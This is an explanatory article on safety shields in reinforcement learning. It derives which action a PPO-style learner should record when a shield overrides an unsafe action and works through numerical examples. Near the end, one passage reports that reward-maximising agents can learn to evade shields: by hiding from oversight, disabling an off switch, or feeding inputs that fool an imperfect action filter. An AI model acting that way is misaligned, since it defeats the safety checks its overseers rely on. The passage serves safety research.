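# Action replacement by shields in policy-gradient and on-policy reinforcement learning

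## What does an on-policy learner assume, and what does a shield change?

In reinforcement learning, a shield checks every action a learning agent chooses before it reaches the environment. If the action could lead to a breach of a safety rule, now or later, the shield replaces it with a safe one. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, took the idea from work on reactive systems, which are programs and circuits that respond continuously to inputs, and applied it to agents that learn by trial and error. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, later found 47 works that give hard safety guarantees during learning, including applications to quadrotors, cars, robot arms and power systems.

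Shields complicate learning for policy-gradient methods, a large family of algorithms whose best-known member is proximal policy optimization (PPO). These algorithms learn from the probabilities the agent assigned to its own actions. When a shield steps in, the environment receives a different action from the one the agent proposed, and published advice conflicts on which of the two to store.

### The policy gradient

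At each time step the agent observes a state $s$ and draws an action $a$ from its policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, a probability distribution over actions with parameters $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks later rewards, and the agent's objective $J(\theta)$ is the expected return. When the set of actions is small, the usual policy is a softmax: the network outputs a number $z_a$, called a logit, for each action, and the action's probability is $\exp(z_a)$ divided by the sum of the exponentials over all actions.

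Two further quantities measure how good a situation is. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the policy picks the first action too. Their difference is the advantage,

$$\mathrm{Adv}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which is positive for an action that does better than the policy's average in that state and negative for one that does worse.

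A policy-gradient method nudges $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$. The obvious obstacle is that a change in the policy also changes which states the agent will meet, and the agent rarely has a formula for that. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the gradient contains no such term. In its score form, their policy gradient theorem reads

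$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)} \big[\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q^\pi(s,a) \,\big],$$

where $d^\pi$ weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, with later visits discounted.

The first factor in the brackets, the gradient of the log-probability, is called the score. It is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action more probable. For a softmax policy, the score's component for the sampled action's logit is one minus that action's probability, and its component for every other logit is minus that other action's probability. A step along the score therefore raises the logit of the sampled action and lowers the rest. The second factor, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is a number whose size scales the step and whose sign determines whether the step goes along the score or against it.

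Bista (2026) stresses in the open textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that the policy gradient differentiates only the log-probability. A trajectory's probability is a product of policy terms and environment terms, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment terms do not contain $\theta$, and their gradient is therefore zero. This lets the learner estimate the gradient from samples while treating a physical robot or a network simulator as a black box.

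Such estimates are noisy. Suppose every action in some state has a return between 100 and 101. An update weighted by the raw return would then greatly increase the probability of whichever action the agent sampled, and the small differences between actions would emerge only after many samples. To reduce this noise, we can subtract from the return a baseline $v(s)$, which may depend on the state but not on the action. This leaves the gradient unchanged on average because the score averages to zero under the policy. An action's probability times its score equals the gradient of that probability, and since the probabilities always sum to 1, their gradients sum to zero.

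Sutton and colleagues note that the choice of $v$ affects none of their theorems but can substantially affect the variance of the estimate. The common choice is an estimate of $V^\pi(s)$, which turns $Q^\pi$ into the advantage. In practice, a second network, the critic, learns to predict $V^\pi$ from observed returns.

### The on-policy condition

The theorem's expectation is over actions $a \sim \pi_\theta$, drawn from the same policy whose log-probability the learner differentiates. Algorithms that need such data are on-policy, while off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions that another policy chose. If an on-policy learner uses trajectories from a different policy, or an older version of its own, the gradient estimate becomes biased, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. The estimate is then wrong on average, so collecting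 more data of the same kind does not correct it.

Interventions can easily break the on-policy condition. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) studied simulated walking robots with a backup controller that takes over when the robot strays too far from its upright pose. They write that PPO and related methods are valid only when the distribution of the collected data matches the policy being trained, and that a takeover mixes a second controller's behaviour into that data. Their controller reacts to states and may keep control for many steps, whereas a shield reacts to one action at a time. When either one intervenes, the environment responds to an action the agent did not sample.

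### PPO and its importance ratio

The plain policy gradient justifies only one update per batch of data, since after that update the policy is no longer the one that gathered the batch. Collecting data is often the expensive part. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to make several passes over each batch. Let $\theta_{\text{old}}$ be the parameters during data collection. For step $t$ of the batch, let $q_t(\theta)$ be the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to the recorded action in the recorded state. The importance ratio is

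$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{q_t(\theta)}{q_t(\theta_{\text{old}})},$$

and PPO maximises the average over the batch of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\, \widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_t\big),$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_t$ is an estimate of the advantage and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, typically 0.2.

The ratio corrects for the drift between the two policies. An action that has become 10 per cent more probable since collection gets 10 per cent more weight, because it would appear that much more often in fresh data. At the start of each round the ratio equals 1 for every sample, so the objective has the same gradient as the ordinary policy-gradient estimate. The advantage plays the same role as before.

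Clipping limits how much the learner can gain from a single sample. If an action's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.65, the ratio is 1.3. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of $+1$, the clipped term is 1.2 and the unclipped term is 1.3. The objective uses the smaller, 1.2, which no longer changes with $\theta$, so the sample contributes no gradient. With an advantage of $-1$, the terms are $-1.2$ and $-1.3$. The smaller is now the unclipped term, $-1.3$, so the sample still contributes a gradient, which lowers the action's probability. Schulman and colleagues call the result a pessimistic bound, since the objective ignores a change in the ratio only when that change would improve the objective. They tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $-0.39$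 with neither clipping nor any other penalty on large changes.

The correction makes sense only if the denominator is the probability with which the recorded action arose when the agent gathered the data. An ordinary implementation meets this condition automatically. It samples an action, records its log-probability, sends that action to the environment and records the reward. Each step in the batch therefore has a single action, to which both the log-probability and the reward belong.

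### How a shield works

A designer first writes the safety rule, such as "once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds", as a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, an algorithm translates the formula into an automaton that tracks violations, combines it with a coarse model of the environment, and solves the result as a game against an adversarial environment. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent inside it.

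Their water-tank example shows how a shield plans ahead. The tank holds 100 litres, water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because closing it early to prevent an overflow would break the three-second rule. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) caution in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee depends on the model, so a shield offers no protection against a hazard the model leaves out. They also describe shields for settings where absolute safety is not achievable, which permit an action as long as the probability of a violation stays below a threshold.

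Krasowski and colleagues divide the ways a shield can handle unsafe actions into replacement, projection and masking. Replacement substitutes a safe action, which may come from a failsafe controller (one that brakes, say) or from a random draw among the safe actions, and need not resemble the agent's choice. Projection substitutes the nearest safe action under some measure of distance. If a car may steer by at most 10 degrees and the agent chooses 14, the car steers by 10. Projection suits continuous actions, but a discrete set may have no sensible measure of distance. Both methods act after the agent has chosen, which is called post-shielding. Masking is a form of pre-shielding that removes the unsafe actions before the agent samples. Whether masking avoids the difficulties described here is a separate question.

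A practical drawback of masking is that it needs the whole set of safe actions at every step. A replacement shield has to check only one action and have one fallback ready. Könighofer and colleagues describe post-shields as generally easy to add to an existing learner because they simply overwrite its actions.

Some notation makes the comparison precise. Let $a$ be the proposed action, which the agent samples from $\pi_\theta$, and let $b$ be the executed action, which reaches the environment. The shield's replacement rule is

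$$K(b \mid s, a),$$

the probability that the shield sends $b$ when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. If $a$ is safe, the rule puts probability 1 on $a$ itself. If $a$ is unsafe, a failsafe shield puts probability 1 on its backup action, a random shield divides the probability equally among the safe actions, and a projection puts all of it on the safe action nearest to $a$. The rule may depend on the state, but in the convergence argument of Alshiekh and colleagues it has to stay the same throughout training.

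Policy and shield together produce the executed policy, the distribution of actions as the environment sees them:

$$\pi_K(b \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, K(b \mid s, a).$$

This differs from $\pi_\theta$ whenever the agent gives any probability to unsafe actions. According to Krasowski and colleagues, projection moves that probability to the boundary of the safe set, a failsafe controller moves it to a single action, and a random draw spreads it equally over all safe actions. They add that the change "might be problematic for on-policy algorithms" but don't discuss it further.

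Because the environment responds only to executed actions, the objective also changes to the shielded return, which is the expected return when the policy acts with the shield in place. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), which also separates a "proposal" policy from the executed action, explicitly uses this objective. It is the natural choice if the shield will stay active after training.

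### An example with three actions

A single state and a single step are enough to show the problem. The agent has three actions, A, B and C, and a softmax policy that gives them probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. C is unsafe, and the shield always replaces it with B. So $K(\mathrm{B} \mid \mathrm{C}) = 1$, while A and B pass through unchanged. The override rate, the share of steps on which the shield changes the action, is 0.5. The executed policy is 0.3 for A, 0.7 for B and zero for C. (Masking would instead rescale the two safe actions to 0.6 and 0.4.)

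In case 1, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, so the shielded return is 0.3. In case 2, A gives 0 and B gives 1, so the shielded return is 0.7. C has no reward of its own in either case because it is never executed. The shield executes B whether the agent proposes B or C, so the reward is the same. This is called action aliasing, where several proposed actions lead to the same executed action and therefore the same outcome.

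### What the learner stores

After an override, the learner has to record the step in its batch. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to do this, and the table uses their names. In all four, the next state and the underlying reward are those the environment returned after the executed action. The last column shows a step in case 2 where the agent proposes C and the shield executes B, and $p$ is the size of the penalty.

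| Record | Action stored | Reward stored | Entry in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | proposed, $a$ | reward for $b$ | C with 1 |
| Adaption penalty | proposed, $a$ | reward for $b$, minus a penalty | C with $1 - p$ |
| Safe action | executed, $b$ | reward for $b$ | B with 1 |
| Both | $a$ and $b$, as two entries | penalised for $a$, plain for $b$ | C with $1 - p$, and B with 1 |

On steps without an override the two actions coincide, no penalty applies, and the four records agree.

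This choice arose early in the method's history. Alshiekh and colleagues had their agent update the executed action with the reward it earned, and suggested giving the overridden proposal either a punishment or the same reward. The first option amounts to the record called "both", although Krasowski and colleagues list the paper under "safe action". The original experiments used Q-learning, a deep Q-network and SARSA, which learn the values of actions and do not differentiate a log-probability. An extra entry for an action the agent had not sampled therefore gave those learners more information.

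Later practice has been mixed. The same survey lists 17 general-purpose methods that use replacement or projection. Six train with the adaption penalty, five with the naive record, two with the safe action, and none with both. The other four use a special algorithm, apply the safeguard only at deployment, or have no record listed.

The advice is also mixed. Krasowski and colleagues expect the naive record to suit on-policy learning, since it updates the agent on actions from its own policy, and they think the safe-action record may suit off-policy learning better. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a post-shield can disrupt the association between an action and its reward, and they recommend tying the reward to the action the shield chose. Applied to PPO, this would favour storing $b$, but they address reinforcement learning in general, and their own demonstrations used a masked version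 of PPO, in which the shield never overrides an action.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that replacing actions inside a stochastic policy causes trouble because such policies rely on the probabilities of their actions. Its experiments therefore apply the safeguard after the policy's output and give PPO no information about it, so PPO has to learn how the safeguarded environment behaves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) instead uses a training method that tries to make interventions rarer and smaller, because frequent interventions open a gap between the actions used to compute the policy gradient and the actions the system executes.

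In the three-action example, the agent proposes C, the environment receives B, and the program must store a log-probability. For C it is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. For B it is $\log 0.2 \approx -1.61$, although B reaches the environment on 70 per cent of steps. The scores differ more sharply. With the logits in the order A, B, C, the score of C is $(-0.3, -0.2, +0.5)$ and the score of B is $(-0.3, +0.8, -0.5)$. A positive advantage on this step would thus raise the logit of C if the program stored C, but lower it if the program stored B. Storing B attributes to the agent a choice it did not make, while storing C keeps the agent's choice but puts in the batch the log-probability of an action that never reached the environment.

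## Is the gradient correct if the agent records the action it proposed?

If the learner stores the proposed action with the reward that followed, its estimate of the gradient of the shielded return is correct on average, even when the shield executed a different action. The policy gradient theorem requires that the agent sampled the recorded action from its own policy, which is true of the proposed action. Anything that happens to the action afterwards, including its replacement, can count as part of the environment's response.

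### The derivation

Take one complete episode $\tau$, with its states, proposed actions and executed actions. At each step the policy draws a proposal, the replacement rule turns it into an executed action, and the environment moves to a new state. The probability of the episode is the product of these factors:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; K(b_t \mid s_t, a_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, b_t),$$

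where $p(s_0)$ is the probability of the starting state and $P$ gives the environment's transition probabilities.

The shielded return $J_K(\theta)$ is the average of the episode's total discounted reward $R(\tau)$ under these probabilities. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of this average is itself an average:

$$\nabla_\theta J_K(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[ R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \big].$$

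As in the case without a shield, only the policy terms contain $\theta$, so the replacement rule and the environment's transition probabilities drop out when we take the gradient, leaving the sum of the scores of the proposed actions.

One more step reduces noise. A proposal at step $t$ cannot affect rewards that arrived earlier, and its score averages to zero given everything that came before, so we can leave those rewards out of its term. The result is

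$$\nabla_\theta J_K(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; G_t \Big],$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards, as the environment paid them for the executed actions. The executed action affects this formula only through the rewards and states that follow it. Its log-probability appears nowhere. The learner needs no formula for $K$, and it need not even know that an override took place. Subtracting a baseline works as it does without a shield.

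### The example with numbers

In case 2 of the three-action example, A earns 0 and B earns 1, and the shield replaces C with B. The table shows the product of each proposal's probability, reward and score, with the logits in the order A, B, C.

| Proposed | Probability | Executed | Reward | Score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | A | 0 | (0.7, −0.2, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| B | 0.2 | B | 1 | (−0.3, 0.8, −0.5) | (−0.06, 0.16, −0.10) |
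| C | 0.5 | B | 1 | (−0.3, −0.2, 0.5) | (−0.15, −0.10, 0.25) |

The products add up to (−0.21, 0.06, 0.15). We can check this directly from the shielded return, which is the probability of proposing any action but A, or 0.7. If we raise C's logit by 0.1 and recompute the softmax, the return rises to 0.715, which matches C's slope of 0.15.

In case 1 only A earns a reward, so the gradient is 0.3 times the score of A, or (0.21, −0.06, −0.15). The two gradients are opposites because the two returns, here 0.3 and 0.7, always add up to 1.

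The positive entry for C in case 2 is correct even though C is unsafe, because under this shield proposing C earns as much as proposing B.

### The shield as part of the environment

The same result follows without a new proof if we draw the boundary of the environment around the shield. Define

$$P_K(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b K(b \mid s, a)\, P(s' \mid s, b), \qquad r_K(s,a) = \sum_b K(b \mid s, a)\, r(s, b).$$

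The transition probabilities and expected rewards that follow each proposal define an ordinary decision process in which the proposal is the action and there are no overrides. The standard policy gradient theorem therefore applies.

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) took this approach with agents that learn from images in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. An object detector located the safety-relevant objects, and a formally verified monitor checked each proposed action. A wrapper around the environment replaced each unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one. Hunt and colleagues left PPO unchanged, and they argue that any guarantee a learning algorithm already has therefore carries over to the wrapped environment.

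They still had to show that the wrapped environment poses the right problem. They proved that a policy that proposes only safe actions behaves the same and gets the same return in both environments. They also proved that every policy in the wrapped environment, even one that proposes unsafe actions, matches a safe policy in the original, namely its executed policy. So the best policy in the wrapped environment gets the same return as the best safe policy in the original.

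Their main theorem also guarantees convergence to the best safe policy, but only for a learner that converges to an optimal policy in the first place. PPO with a neural network has no such general guarantee, but its gradient estimate is still for the right objective.

In four simulated tasks, PPO with the wrapper took no unsafe actions in training, while ordinary PPO took between about 3,700 and 14,000 per task. Final rewards were similar in three tasks, but in adaptive cruise control the wrapped version scored much higher (967 versus 529). Hunt and colleagues tested only recording the proposed action, so the experiment shows that PPO can learn well this way, but not that the proposed action is the best one to record.

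In an appendix, Krasowski and colleagues extend the construction to continuous actions and to any fixed distribution over safe replacements. Their replacement depends only on the state, which covers failsafe controllers and random draws. The same argument holds if the replacement also depends on the proposed action, as $K$ does, so it covers projection too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of two ways to handle projection. The projection becomes part of the transition and reward functions, and the learner applies the usual policy gradient to the unprojected action.

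### Projection and the correction matrix

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) derives the same formula by starting from the policy gradient of the executed policy. For continuous actions, the score of the executed policy is hard to define, because a projection sends a whole region of unsafe proposals to a single point on the boundary of the safe set. The executed policy therefore has spikes there and no ordinary probability density.

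Their Proposition 2 avoids the problem. It multiplies the original sample's score under the original policy by the executed action's advantage under the projected policy. The proof first softens the projection by replacing the hard constraint with a penalty that grows steeply near the boundary. A parameter $\tau$ (here a number, not an episode) sets the penalty's strength. When $\tau$ is positive, nearby proposals lead to different executed actions, so the map from proposed to executed actions has a local inverse.

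The density of an executed action is then the density of the proposal that produced it, times a factor for how much the map locally stretches or squeezes space. For a given proposal, the map does not depend on $\theta$, so this factor drops out of the gradient of the log density, and the executed action has the same score as the proposal. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the map approaches the original projection.

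This proof needs some regularity conditions on the constraints. The episode derivation works without them because it doesn't use the density of the executed action.

Not every projected policy needs a correction, although the paper's abstract promises "simple corrections" for policy gradient methods. The correction matrix in Proposition 1 applies to deterministic policies, whose gradient passes through the action and hence through the projection. For stochastic policies, the conclusion calls for an actor-critic built "in a very specific way", which means scoring the action the agent sampled, before projection. An ordinary implementation that records the proposed action already does this.

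The proposition also helps explain the conflicting advice about which action to record. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic learn from the executed action. This is sound for a critic that takes an action as input, because the outcome depends on what the shield executed, and it is compatible with computing the score for the proposed action. The recommendation doesn't apply to PPO's usual critic, which takes only the state as input.

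Clipping, the simplest form of projection, offers an empirical check. Many continuous-control programs sample from a Gaussian policy, clip the sample to the allowed range and compute the score of the unclipped sample. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, note that this estimator is unbiased but typically has high variance. They derived another estimator and proved that it is also unbiased and has lower variance. They compared the two on a one-step problem, using 10,000 batches of five samples for each setting of the policy, and the averages were nearly equal, as expected if both estimators are unbiased. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends their result to a wider class of policies, again on the condition that the environment responds only to the transformed action.

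### When the replacement depends on the policy

The derivation breaks if the replacement rule contains $\theta$, which happens when a shield consults the agent about the substitute. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one. This respects the agent's preferences, but the replacement now changes as the policy learns. The gradient gains a term:

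$$\nabla_\theta J_K(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \nabla_\theta \log K_\theta(b_t \mid s_t, a_t) \big)\, G_t \Big].$$

Suppose the agent in the example ranks its actions by sampling from its policy without replacement. If C comes first, the next draw is A with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. In case 1 the shielded return is now 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and its true gradient is (0.24, −0.24, 0). If the learner scores only the first draw, it gets (0.12, −0.12, 0), half the true gradient.

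For this type of shield, the gradient estimate in each state is the correct gradient multiplied by the share of proposals that were safe. Its direction is therefore right within a single state, but a network shared across states gives too little weight to those where the shield intervenes most. Scoring the second draw too corrects this, because it treats the ranking as the proposed action and the original derivation then holds again. The convergence argument of Alshiekh and colleagues likewise allows the replacement to depend on the ranking.

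A shield may instead execute whichever safe action the agent currently rates highest. Small changes in $\theta$ then usually leave the replacement unchanged, so the extra term is zero. But when two safe actions swap ranks, the replacement changes abruptly and the return can jump. The gradient doesn't capture these jumps. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a rule. Its agent learns by Q-learning, which has no score to correct, but combining the same shield with PPO would raise the issue.

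Gros and colleagues also consider a less obvious case, in which the shield plans several steps ahead and chooses the safe plan that minimizes an objective. If the objective includes how closely the plan resembles the learned policy, it depends on $\theta$, and Proposition 2 no longer applies as it stands. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, mention another such case, where a supervisor inspects a network's hidden activations and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. The extra term exists there too, but the learner would have no practical way to compute it.

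### When the shield has a memory

Many safety rules depend on the past. In the water-tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield must track how long ago the valve opened. One of their grid-world rules forbids a robot to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, which requires a counter. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) defines a post-shield, in its most general form, as a function of the full history of states and the currently proposed action.

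The derivation still holds if the shield has memory, as long as its internal state updates by a fixed rule. We can then include that state in the episode without adding any term that contains $\theta$. Fujita and Maeda likewise note that their estimator remains unbiased even if the current observation does not contain everything relevant to the future.

Most implementations reduce noise by bootstrapping, which means replacing part of the observed return with the critic's prediction for a later state. This can introduce error because, when two situations look the same to the critic but differ in the shield's memory, the critic can only predict their average return.

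Suppose, in a variation on case 1, that A earns nothing at first but starts a timer inside the shield. On the second step the agent always proposes an action worth 1. The shield permits it only if the timer is running, and otherwise replaces it with an action worth 0. The observation on the second step is the same either way. As before, the total return is 1 if A was executed and 0 if B was. But a critic without access to the timer predicts 0.3 for the second step in every case. If the learner uses that prediction in place of the actual reward, all three proposals have the same estimated return, so the average gradient is zero.

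PPO usually mixes the two approaches through generalised advantage estimation, in which a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the observed rewards get. At $\lambda = 1$ the predictions for later states cancel out, and the estimate is unbiased. At $\lambda = 0.8$ the learner in this example gets (0.168, −0.048, −0.12), which is 80 per cent of the true gradient. Values below 1 are common. Krasowski and colleagues used 0.8 and 0.92 in their two PPO benchmarks, and Hunt and colleagues used 0.98.

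An imperfect critic biases bootstrapped estimates with or without a shield. But if the shield's state is hidden from the critic, more training won't remove the error. Giving the critic that state as an input solves this. Alshiekh and colleagues require the whole learner to receive the state, but the gradient is correct as long as the critic receives it. A policy that also receives the state can learn to use it to choose actions.

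The input can be large because the shield combines the states of the safety automaton with those of the environment model. The game used to build the water-tank shield has 602 states. For simple rules about the present, such as "the level must never fall below 1 litre", the shield may need no memory if the current observation also determines the state of the environment model.

### When the shield changes during training

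Some shields improve as data comes in. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adapts continuously. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) infers the shield itself, which has its own memory, while the agent learns.

A batch gathered under one version of the shield gives a correct gradient for that version. Suppose that in case 1 an update makes the shield replace C with A instead of B. Proposing C now earns 1, the shielded return rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and the gradient changes from (0.21, −0.06, −0.15) to (0.06, −0.16, 0.10). Data from before the update would lower C's logit, although the current gradient raises it. If half the batch comes from each version, the average gradient is (0.135, −0.11, −0.025). This is correct for a shield that replaces C with A or B with equal probability, but the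 agent now faces a shield that always replaces C with A.

On-policy learners discard their data after each round, so changing the shield does limited damage if it happens only between rounds. The critic adapts more slowly, because its predictions still reflect returns under the old shield. A changing shield is a more basic problem for convergence proofs, because the shield and environment then do not form a single fixed decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the replacement distribution to stay constant.

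### Which return the gradient improves

"Unbiased" here refers only to the return with the shield in place. Suppose that in case 2 the unsafe action C would earn −10 if it were executed. Without the shield, the policy's expected return would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.8, with gradient (1.44, 1.16, −2.6). Following this gradient would sharply lower C's logit, whereas following the gradient of the shielded return raises it. The agent can't estimate the unshielded gradient whichever action it records, because C never runs during training and the data contain no information about its true reward.

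This matters whenever the shield will be removed after training. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car on the road only during training, so the policy should not learn to rely on the interventions. They prove that maximising observed reward yields a policy that is optimal with the interventions in place. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise conclude that a post-shield must stay active after learning, whether or not the agent is punished for unsafe proposals.

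A correct gradient of the shielded return reinforces any behaviour that raises that return, including ways around the shield, even if the shield stays on permanently. Langlois and Everitt point out that a reward-maximising agent can gain by steering towards states where the overrides constrain it less, for instance by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch. It can also gain by proposing actions that an imperfect checker wrongly accepts. They cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

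## What goes wrong if the agent records the executed action instead?

Storing the executed action with its log-probability under the agent's policy, known as the "safe action" record, biases the gradient estimate, because the actions are sampled from the executed policy but the scores are computed from the agent's original policy. The method is tempting because it pairs each action with the reward that action earned. Recording the proposed action can look like a mistake, because when the shield replaces an action, the reward is stored with one that never reached the environment.

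### Where the bias comes from

Let $Q_K(s,b)$ be the expected return after the shield executes $b$ in state $s$, with the shield still in place afterwards, and let $v(s)$ be a baseline. In a given state, the executed-action record produces on average the update

$$\hat g(s) = \sum_b \pi_K(b \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\, \big[Q_K(s,b) - v(s)\big].$$

The correct gradient $g(s)$ has the same outcomes but uses the score of the proposal. If we write $\pi_K$ out as a sum over proposals and subtract, we get the bias:

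$$\hat g(s) - g(s) = \sum_{a,b} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, K(b \mid s,a)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]\, \big[Q_K(s,b) - v(s)\big].$$

Without an override, $a$ and $b$ are the same and the term is zero, so all the bias comes from overrides. For a softmax policy, the difference between the two scores is +1 for the executed action's logit, −1 for the proposed action's logit and 0 for the rest. The bias therefore raises the executed action's logit and lowers the proposed action's when an override turns out better than the baseline, and does the reverse when it turns out worse.

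In the three-action example, the shield replaces C with B on half of all steps. The bias is therefore $0.5 \times (r_B - v) \times (0, 1, -1)$, where $r_B$ is the reward for B.

The same mismatch shows up in the average score. Under the agent's own samples this is zero, but under the executed policy it is

$$0.3 \times (0.7, -0.2, -0.5) + 0.7 \times (-0.3, 0.8, -0.5) = (0,\ 0.5,\ -0.5).$$

For any softmax policy, this average is simply the executed policy minus the original one. It is zero only if the two agree.

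### The baseline changes the expected gradient

A baseline normally reduces noise without affecting the expected gradient, because the average score is zero. That average is no longer zero when the agent records the executed action, so the choice of baseline changes the direction in which the agent learns. The table shows the expected updates for the logits of A, B and C, with the exact shielded return as the baseline (0.3 in case 1 and 0.7 in case 2).

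| | Correct gradient | Executed action, no baseline | Executed action, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 (A earns 1, B earns 0) | (0.21, −0.06, −0.15) | (0.21, −0.06, −0.15) | (0.21, −0.21, 0) |
| Case 2 (A earns 0, B earns 1) | (−0.21, 0.06, 0.15) | (−0.21, 0.56, −0.35) | (−0.21, 0.21, 0) |

In case 1, recording the executed action gives the correct gradient without a baseline, but only because every override earns exactly 0 and so contributes nothing. Adding the baseline should not bias the gradient, but here it does. The unsafe action C leads to the worse outcome, and the correct gradient lowers its logit by 0.15. The biased update leaves C's logit unchanged and lowers only B's, although five out of every seven executions of B happen because the agent proposed C. C's probability still falls slightly because A's logit rises, but at only a sixth of the correct rate.

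With an exact baseline, the advantages of the executed actions average to zero, so each logit's update reduces to the probability that its action is executed times that action's advantage. The shield never executes C, so C's update is always zero. The learner is in effect using the gradient for an agent that chose B 70 per cent of the time and never chose C.

Without a baseline, the result depends on where the designer puts the zero of the reward scale. Suppose A earns −1 and B earns −2, as might happen if every step is penalized for the time or energy it uses. A is still better by 1, so the correct gradient is the same as in case 1, but recording the executed action now gives (0.21, −1.06, 0.85). The logit of the unsafe action rises so much that A becomes less probable, even though A is the best action available.

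Research on language models has run into the same problem, because their training data often come from a policy slightly different from the one being trained. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that the usual guarantee for baselines does not carry over to off-policy training. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) explains why. When the average score is zero, the average of reward times score equals their covariance, so adding a constant to every reward does not change it. When the average score is not zero, the two quantities differ, and adding a constant changes the average but not the covariance.

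Han and Hu discuss a remedy called score centring, which subtracts the average score from each sample's score. If we subtract (0, 0.5, −0.5) from every score in the example, we get the last column of the table whatever the baseline. The result no longer depends on the reward's zero point, but it is still wrong because the scores are computed for actions the agent did not choose.

### The part that imitates the shield

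We can split the biased update into two parts by writing $V_K(s)$ for the exact shielded value of the state and $\mathrm{Adv}_K$ for $Q_K - V_K$:

$$\hat g(s) = \sum_b \pi_K(b \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\, \mathrm{Adv}_K(s,b) \;+\; \big[V_K(s) - v(s)\big] \sum_b \pi_K(b \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid s).$$

The last sum is again the average score. A supervised learner copying the executed actions would follow the same direction, since it raises their average log-probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, as supervised learning where the labels are the actions the agent took, weighted by how well they turned out. If the agent records the executed actions, some of those labels come from the shield.

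In case 2 without a baseline, this imitation turns an increase of 0.15 in C's logit into a decrease of 0.35, so the agent learns to propose B directly. That would help if the designer planned to remove the shield later, or if overrides were undesirable in themselves.

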